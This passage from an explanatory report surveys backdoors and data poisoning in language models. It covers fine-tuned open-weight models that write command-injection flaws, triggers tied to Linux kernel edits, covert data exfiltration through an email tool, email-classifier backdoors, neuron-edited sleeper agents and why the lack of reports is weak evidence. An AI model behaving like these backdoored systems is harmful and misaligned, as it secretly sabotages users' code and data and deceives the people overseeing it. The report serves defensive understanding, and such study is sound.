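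The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, would require roughly 10,000 comments that survive every filter. Planted web text can probably reach training sets, but these results don't show that a comment campaign would noticeably change a finished assistant. If a campaign did succeed, the assistant would give slanted answers on a chosen topic. This would not be a backdoor, because the preference has no trigger.

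### Poisoned models and datasets

An attacker can avoid the web's filters by fine-tuning an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and sharing the altered copy. Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (July 2026) reported that security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear had done the fine-tuning in about an hour for under $100. Paxton-Fear lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works with the code-security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026).

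According to *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), Paxton-Fear first taught a model a new coding style, which it kept using even when directly told to go back to the old one. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands. The model regularly produced the flaw, including on unfamiliar subjects. Larger models were easier to change than small ones.

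Antipov calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If the model writes insecure code in ordinary work, without a trigger, a security review of a few samples could reveal the flaw. A test that checks only whether the programs run would miss it.

Other demonstrations did have triggers, which were part of the victim's ordinary work. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes backdoors in five open-weight models that acted only when a user asked for changes to a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Every such request produced a potentially malicious change, while the models behaved normally on all the other tasks in the test. Antipov also describes a model built by David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin, that secretly sent data out through an email tool during drug-development tasks.

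*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a backdoor that took fewer than 100 examples and half an hour on one graphics processor to train. One version made a model classify any email from the author's domain as safe, however malicious it was. This is the same kind of trigger-controlled misclassification that Gu and colleagues demonstrated with a road-sign classifier.

These attackers controlled the whole training process, but to do harm they would still have to persuade someone to use the altered model. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, makes this objection to Semgrep's warnings about such models. A tampered copy is a new file with a different hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Anyone who checks the hash against the original developer's release will notice the switch. The post adds that customers of a closed model can't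 make this check, because the provider can replace the model without telling them.

The objection holds for altered copies. It fails if the original developer trained on poisoned data, because the official release then contains the backdoor and its hash matches. It also fails when a company downloads a clean model and fine-tunes it on a poisoned dataset. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned about this route for coding agents in *Trained to betray*. Their research at Microsoft concerns poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Either can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. Hu and colleagues planted this kind of payload through pretraining.

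Two days earlier, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) had presented a backdoor that needs no poisoned data. The researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, and found that leading AI agents could detect the unusual edits. That is encouraging for defending against this kind of model poisoning, but training on poisoned data usually changes weights throughout a network, so the same search might not find a backdoor planted that way.

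### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

None of these cases is a confirmed example of a planted trigger causing damage in a deployed model. A backdoor becomes a confirmed incident only if someone supplies the trigger, someone notices the result, an investigator traces it to the training data, and the company makes it public. Each step can easily fail. A flaw that a backdoored model adds to a Linux file looks like any other programming mistake, and the person who finds it will probably fix it without investigating the model's training data.

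Suppose ten deployed models contain backdoors. For each one, in a given year, there is a 30% chance that the trigger appears, then a 50% chance that someone notices, a 20% chance that an investigator finds the cause and a 50% chance that anyone publishes it. These invented figures give each backdoor a 1.5% chance of becoming a public case. The chance of no public cases at all is

$$(1-0.015)^{10} \approx 86\%$$

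With no backdoors anywhere, the chance of a year without reports would be 100%, so such a year hardly helps to tell ten backdoors from none. With 100 backdoors the chance falls to about 22%, so a lack of reports is better evidence against very widespread use. It is also better evidence against severe indiscriminate poisoning, which would cause errors that customers see every day.

Attackers may also have had little reason to poison training data so far, because stealing a password is quicker for most criminals. The malicious releases that Kovacs describes could steal credentials as soon as a developer started Python, the programming language the toolkit uses. Someone who poisons web pages has to wait for a developer to collect them, train a model on them and release it, and the backdoor may still not work.
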